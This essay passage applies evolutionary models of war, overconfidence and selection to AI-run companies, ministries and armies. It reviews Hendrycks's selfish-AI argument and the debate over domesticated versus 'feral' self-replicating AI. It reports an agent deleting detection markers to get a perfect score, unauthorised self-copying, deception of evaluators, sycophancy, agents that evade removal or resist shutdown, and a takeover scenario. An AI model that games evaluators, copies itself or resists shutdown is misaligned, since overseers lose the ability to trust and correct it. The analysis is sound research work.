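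Choi and Bowles had no evidence that genes for these traits exist. In *Evidence from over 30 studies suggests the existence of evolved adaptations*, Bartusevičius, Amini Hajibashi and colleagues (2026) now report psychological evidence that humans have adapted to war. Such adaptations need not make people fight regardless of circumstances. In *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham describe war as a strategy for acquiring and defending resources and reject the idea of a single instinct for war.

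War selects more strongly for the ability to win wars than for the tendency to start them. Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, defined belligerence as a trait that makes a man's group more likely to attack and bravery as one that makes it more likely to win. Selection for bravery is at least twice as strong as selection for belligerence, because bravery helps in defence as well as in attack.

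Their formulas show that belligerence and bravery spread only if they reduce a man's reproductive success slightly. In one example, each group has 50 men and 50 women, and a tenth of each generation moves away. A fifth of groups attack, half of the attacks succeed, and the winners replace half of each defeated group. When belligerence among all the men raises their group's chance of attacking by ten percentage points, it spreads only if it reduces each man's reproductive success by less than about 0.4%. Bravery that raises the chance of winning by ten points can spread even if it reduces a man's reproductive success by about 1.6% in each battle. The limit for belligerence falls below 0.2% if a quarter of each generation moves away, and to about 0.1% if only a tenth does but the men are unrelated.

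The limits also depend on who decides. Lehmann and Feldman assumed that fathers determine how brave their sons are, and noted that selection for bravery could be up to 50% weaker if the sons decided for themselves. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* points out that evolutionary studies of war have paid little attention to who influences the decision to fight and how their interests differ. Ministers who order a war are in much the same position as the fathers, because other people take most of the physical risk.

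States are far larger than these groups, and kinship cannot hold them together. Lehmann and Feldman expect that belligerence and bravery could spread in groups of any size if people learned them, but only under particular conditions. Even then, war might not make every group belligerent. In *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favors polymorphism in belligerence and bravery*, Mullon and Lehmann modelled groups that raid each other's resources and found that selection favours a mix of types, as it does in the hawk-dove game.

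### Overconfidence

An army may also start wars because it misjudges its chances. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled contestants who claim a resource whenever they think they are stronger than their rival. If both claim it, they fight, the fight harms both, and the stronger one takes the resource. If everyone judged strength accurately, there would be no fights, because the weaker contestant would never claim the resource. When contestants are unsure how strong their rivals are, those who overrate themselves can gain. They take resources that a stronger but cautious rival leaves unclaimed, and they don't avoid fights they would have won.

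In the simulations, overconfidence took over when the resource was worth more than about 0.7 times the loss from fighting. Below that ratio, contestants evolved to be underconfident. For a prize of 20, the ratio is 0.2 if the loss is 100, which favours underconfidence, and 0.8 if the loss is 25, which favours overconfidence. The threshold falls to 0.45 if a winner's loss is only a fifth of a loser's. Accurate self-assessment is stable only at the threshold, and the bias grows as contestants become less certain about their rivals.

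Armies and firms could acquire this bias through imitation or learning as well as inheritance, so an institution could come to overrate itself without anyone intending it. Better information about rivals would reduce the bias, and large enough losses from fighting would turn it into underconfidence. Johnson and Fowler predict that overconfidence will be especially common with new or complex technologies, provided that the prize is large enough compared with those losses. An army that has never used its AI systems in a war would have unusually little evidence for its estimates.

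### The parable of the tribes

In all of these models, restraint survives under some conditions. By contrast, Schmookler (1984) argued in *The Parable of the Tribes* that competition between societies eventually leaves them unable to choose restraint. He wanted to explain why civilisation had brought so much slavery, tyranny and war, which would be puzzling if people had always chosen what best met their needs.

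Schmookler imagined a group of tribes living within reach of one another, all but one of which want peace. The ambitious tribe destroys one neighbour. It conquers another and remakes it to serve its own purposes. A third flees to some undesirable place, and the aggressor takes over its land. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by adopting the aggressor's weapons and organisation. The ways of power spread in every case, and so "no one is free to choose peace", as he put it. Jack Miles, Schmookler's editor, gives Japan as an example of imitation. It industrialised in self-defence and then set out to build a colonial empire like those of the West.

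The parable leaves out alliances. Suppose the aggressor has a strength of 30 and its four neighbours have 10 each. If the neighbours unite, they have 40 and can stop it. But if it absorbs one of them first, it has 40 and the other three have 30. The neighbours therefore have to act early, yet each would rather leave the fighting to the others, as some members of the Hansa did. States have still united against aggressors many times, for example when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Allies do need power, as Schmookler's argument implies, but none has to become as strong or as centralised as the aggressor.

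Deterrence can also protect a society without making it aggressive, because a society that is able to retaliate needs weapons but does not have to attack anyone. Switzerland has kept a conscript army and has not fought a foreign war since 1815. Japan followed the West in building both factories and an empire, but it needed only the factories for its defence.

Trade can make restraint more rewarding than conquest if aggressors lose access to it. In a hawk-dove game with a prize of 20 and a loss of 25 from injury, adding a gain of 8 from trade for each of two doves who meet cuts the share of hawks from 80% to 44% and raises the average payoff from 2 to 10. If each dove gains at least 10 from trade, hawks cannot spread in a population of doves. But an aggressor with something essential to sell may keep its customers. European countries went on buying Russian gas after Russia seized Crimea in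 2014.

Schmookler himself recognised some limits to his argument. He thought that weak societies could survive for centuries before a stronger one reached them. He also observed that conquest among modern industrial societies had changed the defeated rather little. He expected conquest to transform the defeated most when the victor had won because of a major cultural difference.

Schmookler compared the selection of societies with that of the British moths that became darker as coal dust covered their surroundings. But people, unlike moths, know that power is a problem, and he pointed out that moths with human intelligence would have looked for ways to darken themselves. The tribe that arms in self-defence likewise knows what it is doing and why. So a general rise in power that nobody wanted can come from societies responding to a threat as well as from selection among them.

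### Power without fighting

The parable is about power, which is broader than violence. Schmookler counted technology, organisation and ideology among its sources, and he thought selection could favour power even when it was not a society's main concern. An institution can keep gaining resources and control without escalating any conflict. Conditions that favour restraint in fighting may therefore do nothing to limit power-seeking.

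Restrained contests may increase the rewards for size. Maynard Smith used the term "tournaments" for contests such as pushing matches between deer, which the larger and stronger animal wins. Selection therefore favours size and strength until they become a disadvantage elsewhere, for example in escaping from predators. Two armies that deter each other can similarly keep buying weapons they never use, until the expense begins to harm the rest of each country.

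Rivals can waste just as much without touching each other. In what Maynard Smith called a display, two animals threaten each other until one gives up, and both pay for the time and energy spent. In a stable population, the length of time that contestants will persist varies at random. The chance that one is willing to spend more than *x* is

*e*^(−*x*/*V*).

If the prize is worth 20, each contestant uses up resources worth 10 on average, so together they use up as much as the prize is worth. The average payoff is zero, which is lower than in any of the hawk-dove examples with the same prize, even though nobody is injured. Two ministries that compete for a new responsibility by adding staff and computing capacity could waste as much, and both would still be larger afterwards.

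An institution can outcompete rivals it never confronts by growing faster than they do. A ministry that always asks for slightly more money than it needs, and never returns any, will come to control a larger share of the budget than more modest ministries. Making war more expensive would not stop this growth, but capping the ministry's budget might.

Selecting for output can also increase aggression if the two traits tend to occur together. Trimmer and colleagues describe research on quail that live in groups. When breeders selected the individual birds that laid the most eggs, the new groups did significantly worse than when breeders selected whole groups. The most productive birds also tended to be aggressive, so selecting them made the next generation more aggressive, although the breeders had only wanted eggs.

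## Would organisations run by AI evolve faster than human ones?

The models of aggression and restraint assume that successful behaviour passes faithfully from one generation to the next. Animals pass it on through their genes, but human organisations have no equally reliable way to copy themselves. For this reason, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that companies hardly evolve. An organisation whose staff are software could copy itself much more exactly and try out changes more easily and more often.

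### Why companies barely evolve

Companies compete, sometimes fail and occasionally spin off new companies, so they seem to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Yudkowsky objected that companies meet them too weakly. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and a chief executive cannot divide in two like a bacterium. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about four generations.

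Suppose that each round of competition makes the surviving companies one point more efficient on average, and that their successors keep a fraction *r* of everything that sets them apart from a newly founded company. However long the competition lasts, the gain that successors inherit levels off at

*r*/(1 − *r*) points.

If successors keep half of the difference, the inherited gain never exceeds one point. If they keep 99%, it can reach 99 points.

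DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Even so, a new gene with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and spreading takes about 768 generations. Complex adaptations need many such genes, each useful only once earlier ones are in place. Yudkowsky estimated that companies had been through ten generations at most.

He accepted that bankruptcy weeds out incompetent companies, so the survivors are more competent than average. Long-lived stars are likewise more likely to be visible in the night sky, but they do not pass their longevity on to new stars. A single round of selection cannot build anything complicated. In his view, people design the complicated parts of a company, and its survival adds only a little information about whether the design was good.

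The writer Gwern Branwen notes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that a business makes millions or billions of decisions, but bankruptcy gives only one bit of feedback on all of them together. Nobody can tell from it whether the company failed because of its accountant, its location or a war abroad. Gwern also points out that large differences in efficiency between companies persist for a long time. If the best companies could clone themselves, they would have taken over one industry after another. In practice, a spun-off division may lack whatever made its parent successful.

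A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can have large effects without building anything complicated. For example, a machine might copy itself until a separate circuit stops it. If that circuit breaks in one machine and its copies inherit the fault, they will soon outnumber all the others. An army's rule of promoting officers for winning engagements is almost as simple as that fault, so competition could spread it even if organisations evolve too slowly to build anything elaborate.

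### What companies pass on

Economists who apply evolution to companies usually treat routines, a firm's habitual ways of doing things, as the inherited material. Nelson and Winter (1982) based their theory on routines in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*. Employees know much of a routine without being able to put it into words, which makes routines persistent but hard to copy perfectly.

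Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, describes how the resulting models work. Firms have routines for producing goods, deciding how much to invest, and searching for better methods. In each round, firms produce goods, the market sets prices, and profitable firms expand. Sometimes a firm's research finds a better technique, which rivals copy after a delay.

Nelson also explains how routines differ from genes. An animal can't change its genes, but a firm can change its routines and has procedures for doing so. Firms also have no natural size or life span, so a routine can spread without any firm reproducing. If one of ten equal-sized firms has a better way of managing stock and grows until it supplies half the market, its routine governs 50% of sales instead of 10%, even though it is still the only firm using it.

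If every firm adjusted at once to new conditions, selection would have no effect. *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (2006) argues that an evolutionary theory needs firms to adjust slowly, and may not need routines. In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman had argued that firms are slow to adjust because competition favours organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions, which requires them to keep much the same structure from day to day. Selection therefore produces organisations that resist change. When conditions shift, many die instead of adapting, and new organisations replace them.

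### A scale of Darwinian processes

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but still produces some variation, and success depends more on an individual's own characteristics than on luck. It also helps if small changes usually have small effects, so that a population can improve step by step.

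In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich apply this scale to AI. They place empires and human societies among the marginal cases, because these grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves exactly and so produce no new variants.

*Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* defends the biologist Ford Doolittle's idea that things can undergo selection without reproducing. It quotes and disputes Godfrey-Smith's description of such selection as "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". On Doolittle's account, things that happen to acquire protective traits last longer and so have time to acquire more. A ministry has no offspring, but it could evolve this way over a century by gaining a legal guarantee of its budget, then a monopoly on some kind of expertise, and then allies in parliament.

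Reproduction can also be hard to tell from alteration. Godfrey-Smith counts retroviruses such as HIV as clear cases of reproduction, even though the infected cell builds the new virus particles on the parent's pattern, using no material from the parent. He is much more doubtful about prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold, because a prion only reshapes something that already exists. AI systems could spread between organisations in both ways. A company that founds a subsidiary from copied files and instructions creates a new organisation with an obvious parent, as in the retrovirus case. If a rival installs the same files in its existing offices, the process is closer to what a prion does, because it changes one aspect of an organisation that already has its own history.

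### What software changes

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines companies in which AI systems at least as capable as people do every job, including management. He is only 25% sure that his description is roughly right. Such a company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together. Copies of one AI executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. Gwern asked why excellent companies do not clone themselves, and Patel answers that companies made of software could.

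Copying a file also avoids a source of error in human learning. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, stress that people partly reconstruct what they learn from others, and that models of cultural selection tend to leave this out. A new employee who watches a colleague handle complaints will end up with a slightly different method, whereas a copied agent starts with the same one. But much of a company lies outside its files, so a copy of a bank would lack the original's licence and its customers' trust.

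Exact copying alone would stop evolution because nothing would vary, but software also makes variation easy. A human company may need a year to reorganise its sales department and another to see whether sales improve. An AI-run company could give 1,000 copies of a sales agent slightly different instructions and keep the version that sells the most. Picking one version out of 1,000 can supply up to about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000) per round, whereas a decade in which half of all companies fail supplies 1 bit about each survivor.

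Rounds can be much shorter too, but only where results come quickly. A variant with a 10% advantage needs 48 rounds to grow from 1% to half of a population, which could take just two days if agents competed for hourly sales. A bank that tries new mortgage rules still has to wait years to see which borrowers default, and an army may wait decades for a war. Simulations can shorten the wait, but selection then favours variants that succeed in the simulation.

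Software can also pass on what it learns in use, whereas an animal's offspring do not inherit the skills it has learned. Patel describes a central system that sends out specialised copies of itself and later absorbs what each has learned.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much inherited learning could speed up adaptation. In its model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. The chance that action A succeeds has just risen from 40% to 60%. A lineage now grows fastest in the long run if 60% of its members choose A, but only one individual in 10,000 belongs to such a lineage. In the other lineages, 40% still choose A.

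With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to cut the growth it loses to outdated behaviour by 99%. It takes 22 generations if the outdated lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the gap each generation and passing on the improvement. If that lineage also tries one random variant per generation, which can close up to half the remaining gap, the time falls to 6.2 generations. With ten variants to choose from, it falls to 3.9.

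The model assumes that learning and search always move behaviour in the right direction. In the model, faster adaptation can involve less selection, because an outdated lineage that learns soon behaves almost like its better-adapted rival, and neither has much advantage over the other. The population improves mainly because its members change, and only slightly because some reproduce more than others.

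### Fast learning towards the wrong target

Learning and search depend on a measure of success, which may be wrong. Lo and Zhao also consider agents whose evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. They approach the wrong target as quickly as they would the right one, and testing more variants gets them there sooner. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose AI agents rewrite their own code, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that researchers used to detect when it reported using a tool it hadn't used.

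In the model, selection eventually corrects such an error because it depends on actual reproduction, not on the evaluator, but this may take a very long time. Suppose the evaluator rewards choosing action A 55% of the time when 60% would be best. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, a lineage that chooses A 60% of the time grows only about 0.5% faster per generation than one that chooses it 55% of the time. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the faster-growing lineage needs roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

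In Gwern's account of markets, companies plan and learn quickly but may pursue the wrong things, and bankruptcy is a slow, crude check on them. Patel relies on the same check when he doubts that one automated company would take over the whole economy, since a company that grew too large could lose touch with what customers want. No competitor can put a ministry out of business. If a ministry's agents learned to maximise the number of cases they closed, they could become very good at it without solving anyone's problem. Nobody would have chosen that result, but it would come from a bad measure, not from selection among ministries.

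### What could weaken selection

Companies can combine software from many sources, which makes their ancestry hard to trace. One company might rent a model from a supplier, take its accounting agent from a second company and imitate the sales methods of a third. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when improvements pass so freely between lineages. They acknowledge that bacteria also exchange genes often, but bacteria certainly evolve. Even if a company has no identifiable parent, its accounting agent may have a clear line of descent, and selection can act on the agent.

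Redesign is a more serious obstacle. Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to change more through large leaps, planned by people or other AI systems, than through small variations. A new model could make years of small adjustments to the old one useless. An AI-run company could also rewrite its whole staff's instructions overnight, whereas Hannan and Freeman's theory depends on organisations being hard to change. Software makes an organisation easier to copy but also easier to change, and the easier change becomes, the less often competitors have to fail before a better practice spreads.

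Companies that all rent the same few models may also differ too little for selection to have much effect. Yudkowsky made this point about tiny self-copying machines, which would hardly evolve if their designers kept them nearly identical. By the Price equation, the average of a trait changes each round by the advantage of each extra point multiplied by the trait's variance. Suppose companies score between 0 and 100 for aggressiveness in negotiations, and each extra point makes a company grow 0.1% faster. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10, their variance is 100, and the average rises by 0.1 points per round. If shared models reduce the standard deviation to 2, the variance is 4 and the average rises by only 0.004 points, 1/25 as much.

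Shared models do not remove all the variation. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experimental market differed only in their written instructions, yet selection still made them more accurate. Companies that rent the same model can likewise differ in their instructions, data and tools. But if the model itself makes every customer's agents a little too aggressive, competition among the customers cannot correct this. They would have to wait for the supplier to change the model, or switch to another supplier.

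Chance also matters more when there are few competitors. Suppose a new practice appears in one company and gives it a 3% advantage per generation. Among 1,000 companies, standard population genetics gives the practice about a 6% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 0.1% for a practice that makes no difference. Among five companies, the chances are about 22% with the advantage and 20% without it. If five suppliers competed to provide AI to governments, luck would influence the winning system's habits much more than any small advantage those habits gave it.

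### How far this had gone by late 2026

By late 2026, AI agents could meet most of the conditions for rapid evolution inside a single organisation. In September, OpenAI ran about 10,000 of them at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The agents tried different approaches and built on one another's promising results. They reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours, then spent another 17 formalising and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lo and Zhao also describe AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and tests the results. However, these agents work on tasks that people set and do not have to compete for survival.

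There is much less evidence of whole companies that run on AI. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on the fully AI-managed company as one commentator's vision, in which people would still be responsible for improving the AI's work. *The AI-Only Firm of the Future* (2025), a paper by the consultancy BCG, left open whether companies without employees were five or 15 years away. Neither source measures how much work agents already do in existing companies. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of population met the conditions.

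| | Agents and their instructions | Companies | Ministries and armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying | Yes | Only the parts that are software | Only the parts that are software |
| Useful variation | Yes, and cheap | Yes, though shared models may narrow it | Yes, mostly between countries |
| Short cycles | Where results are quick to measure | Rarely | No |
| Many competitors | Yes | In some industries | No |

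AI would speed up evolution least among ministries and armies, because there would still be few of them and few wars. The agents inside a ministry could change much faster. If a defence ministry used thousands of agents to plan patrols, and each week copied the ones whose patrols made the most contact with the enemy, its army could become more aggressive within months, long before a war showed whether the aggression helped.

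## Do humans control what is selected in AI?

If a defence ministry copied its calmest patrol-planning agents instead of the ones that make the most contact with the enemy, its army would become more cautious. Whether fast evolution is dangerous therefore depends on the selection criteria and on who sets them. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would set them and would favour selfish AI. His critics reply that people decide which AI systems to build, sell and copy, much as breeders decide which dogs mate.

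### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, relied on three premises:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition among companies and among armed forces will largely determine which systems spread, despite people's efforts to make AI safe.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the exceptions in nature will not lead AI systems to treat humans well.

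He concluded that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Companies and armies adapt AI models to their own needs, so the models vary, and some sell better than others. Models inherit traits from earlier ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before.

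To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI produces advertisements. Employees check its work at first but stop after it goes a long time without mistakes. Later the company gives the AI access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire, because companies that resist this trend lose to those that follow it. He also argues that developers have been giving up safety for performance for decades. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand. In this example, though, the developers knew what they were giving up, so incentives explain the change at least as well as selection does.

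Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He expects an agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law to outperform one that has to obey it, because the first agent has more options. An agent built into a company's daily operations will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Animals help their relatives and those who return favours, but AI systems are not our relatives, and they may have little to gain from our favours once they surpass people at everything.

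The advantage of breaking rules depends on how well they are enforced. Suppose a law-abiding agent earns its company 100 a month and an illegal shortcut would add 10. If the authorities catch 5% of offences and the fine is 100, the shortcut costs 5 in fines on average, so an agent that takes it earns 105. If each kind of agent multiplies in proportion to its earnings, those that take the shortcut will grow from 1% to half of the population in about 94 months. If the authorities catch 20% of offences, the average cost rises to 20, and the shortcut loses 10. An agent that breaks the law only for profit would then behave like one that never breaks it.

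Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. He often counts an AI as selfish when it takes over a task and leaves a person without a job, a standard the mechanical loom would also meet. This broad definition makes the third premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming. To show that AI will resist control or seize resources, he needs to explain why those particular traits would help it spread.

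### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise requires only Lewontin's conditions, which dogs bred in a kennel also meet. His third premise concerns blind selection, in which nobody sets the criteria. In domestication, people control reproduction, so the result depends on what they want. Breeders have killed dogs that attacked people or prevented those dogs from mating, and many breeds became docile as a result. Hendrycks had set this distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it determines which traits result.

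Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated, and therefore far from the clearest cases on Godfrey-Smith's scale of Darwinian processes. Developers decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Even when they use genetic algorithms, they set up the environment and can stop the process. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance, which would put such systems at a disadvantage.

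A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select weapons for lethality, and that some dog breeds threaten even their owners. The patrol-planning agents would also count as domesticated, because officials choose which ones to copy. But officials might copy agents that make contact with the enemy because contact seems to them a sign of diligence. Aggression would then be a correlated trait, which spreads only because it accompanies the trait that officials want. The army would acquire a goal that nobody chose, even though people controlled which agents were copied.

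Flattery could spread in the same way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic. On this view, AI will not try to dominate its users, but it may confirm their unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. Hendrycks had warned that people who reward answers they believe are right will sometimes reward AI for repeating their own mistakes. A minister who keeps replacing sceptical AI advisers with agreeable ones could become overconfident about a war, even if none of the advisers sought power.

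### Aircraft and reactors

Safety can improve under competition. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers care about safety, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the company. Better engineering and national and international regulation also helped make flying safer.

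Their other example is nuclear power, where early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would erode safety standards. Standards rose instead, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste. Some analysts think the rules are now so strict that they have held back a technology that could have reduced air pollution and climate change.

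Nuclear power and aviation show that an industry can compete and become safer, but neither shows that competition made it safer. Many nuclear operators were state-owned or had a local monopoly, so regulators probably did more for safety there than rivals did. Competition had a clearer role in aviation, because crashes harm the airlines' own customers. By contrast, most of the people an army's patrol agents might hurt are foreigners, who have no say in what the ministry buys.

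Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can cause harm in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than large AI models. But breeders knew nothing about molecular genetics either, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich argue that this ignorance does not make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. That seems right, but people who don't fully understand what they are selecting can still end up with traits they did not want.

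### AI that reproduces without supervision

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing power over many generations. Such systems could become domineering and resist being switched off, which they call "going feral". They add that even these systems might escape blind selection if they were intelligent enough to plan their own successors.

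Researchers discussed how close AI has come to this point in an exchange this year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It began in April with a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They call domestication a "breeder" scenario and blind selection an "ecosystem" scenario. In ecosystem scenarios, even very simple digital organisms have evolved cheating, parasitism and deception. The three researchers think that current work on AI that improves and deploys itself is moving towards an ecosystem scenario.

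*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives a reason to doubt that the history of dogs and cattle is reassuring. Breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it to deceive people and escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Greater ability may not give a bad tendency to an agent that writes software and handles money, but it can let the agent do more damage with any bad tendency it has.

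The three researchers also argue that nobody is in overall charge of AI's evolution. After a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and modify it. The developer may have selected it for docility, but a social media platform may then select versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may select versions that are good at attacking computers. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also bred dogs in many different directions, and that this was not blind selection. If an AI product turned out to be addictive, he would blame people's pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes. His answer works best when the breeders want different things, but armies that face similar rivals may all want much the same thing.

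Attempts to eliminate AI that copies itself could also make it harder to eliminate, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million copies of a rogue agent, and 100 of them can evade removal. A sweep that deletes 99.9% of the others leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and the 100 evasive ones, whose share has risen from 0.01% to 9%. If the population grows back and a second sweep works equally well, evasive copies will make up 99% of the survivors. But this happens only if the survivors supply the next generation. A company that deletes a faulty agent and reinstalls a clean version from its own files starts again with no evasive copies.

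Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, but he does not expect a catastrophe. Programmers have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He condensed his argument into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he called the three researchers' assessment of how close the danger is "overstated".

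In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses. A ministry that tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If the ministry then uses the agent a million times a year, it should expect ten disasters each year. Müller and colleagues also reported that AI systems had already copied themselves without authorisation.

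Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that judging AI by its behaviour carries some risk, but observes that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and temperament long before anybody understood genes. However, a ministry that misjudges an AI agent may install thousands of copies before the first failure, so its mistake can spread further than a breeder's misjudgment of one puppy.

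The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues argue that because some experts think society could collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider plausible. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores what people lose by doing without a technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how near the danger is than about this remedy.

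### Measuring how close AI has come

A ban requires some way to tell when a system has begun to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed that regulators check for five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances of itself
- whether its instructions, memories or code persist from one version to the next
- whether anything changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
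- whether rewards, markets or other pressures select among the results
- whether the system has access to the outside world, for example through cloud services or an organisation's workflows

Developers of the most consequential agents would also have to record each version's ancestry. Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised, and would require shutdown tests before release. These rules would make it harder for AI to go feral but would do less to prevent bad choices by breeders. The ministry with the patrol agents could keep perfect ancestry records, approve every new copy and pass every shutdown test while its army grew more aggressive each week. The five-part check might still help, because somebody would have to write down that the ministry was selecting for contact with the enemy.

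Concentrating on escape can also distract from traits that are dangerous in an obedient system. Ramsey and Tao argued this year that selfishness is not what makes evolving AI dangerous. The patrol agents fit that view, since they could start a war without any interest in their own survival. Intelligence isn't necessary for danger either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate mammals despite having no mind.

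### What a formal model adds

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's argument was purely verbal. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for a formal model in which people spread the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and can use contracts to give AI incentives, as employers do with staff. Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since few try to hire ruthless employees.

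*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models something like the first feature. AI systems design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each system gets for producing them. Despite this control, average fitness can fall, even to zero, because a system that does well now may design poor successors. But fitness converges on the highest level the systems can reach if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of successors just like itself.

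However, people may not get what they meant to select. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection will favour both ability and deception. Suppose evaluators want only good work, and one system deserves a score of 90 and gets it, while another deserves 85 but gets 95 by making its work look better than it is. If each system's computing power is multiplied every round by a factor proportional to its score, the second system's share grows from 1% to half in about 85 rounds.

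This result weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. When critics suggested that an AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders, Boudry and Friederich answered that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception could not explain how selfishness evolved. In Harris's model, deception spreads without any selfish motive, because evaluators mistake it for quality. Boudry has since argued that a language model's deception is only apparent, because the model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but if developers keep the versions that evaluators rate highest, a version's future does depend on whether it deceives the evaluators. His better argument is that AI companies retrain models caught deceiving people, but retraining works only against deception that somebody notices.

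Better tests help but may not be enough. Eicher (2026) found in a simulation that some deceptive traits could take over even when test scores correlated strongly with a system's true value. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would prevent flattery, but objective criteria can also reward the wrong behaviour, as counting the times a patrol meets the enemy can. Harris also proves that a system with the highest possible fitness can be catastrophic for people if there is no limit to the harm it might do.

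*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) treats people and AI as two populations that affect each other's growth. Behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI system's immediate reproduction, but it can strengthen people's capacity to support AI later. Selection therefore favours a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour under some conditions, and no helpful behaviour under others. These models leave open whether AI will become selfish, but they show that it depends on what behaviour people reward and how well they can judge it.

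### Breeders who compete

Competition may shape what people reward. A dog lover who insists on gentle puppies can go on breeding them at a loss, but a company that insists on cautious AI may lose its business to a less careful rival. The criteria in use would then change even if no company changed its own. Boudry and Friederich concede that competition among companies can produce results that none of them intended, but maintain that consumer preferences, regulation and liability law can still keep those results acceptable.

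In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a less hopeful account of what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, which lead to much the same result whichever people or machines carry out the steps. In his main example, companies adopt software to assist their managers and then let it replace them. The most automated companies grow fastest and trade increasingly with one another. They keep expanding production until they threaten resources that people need to survive, and by then people can no longer stop them. Replacing one company's chief executive or AI would make little difference, because other companies would take over its role.

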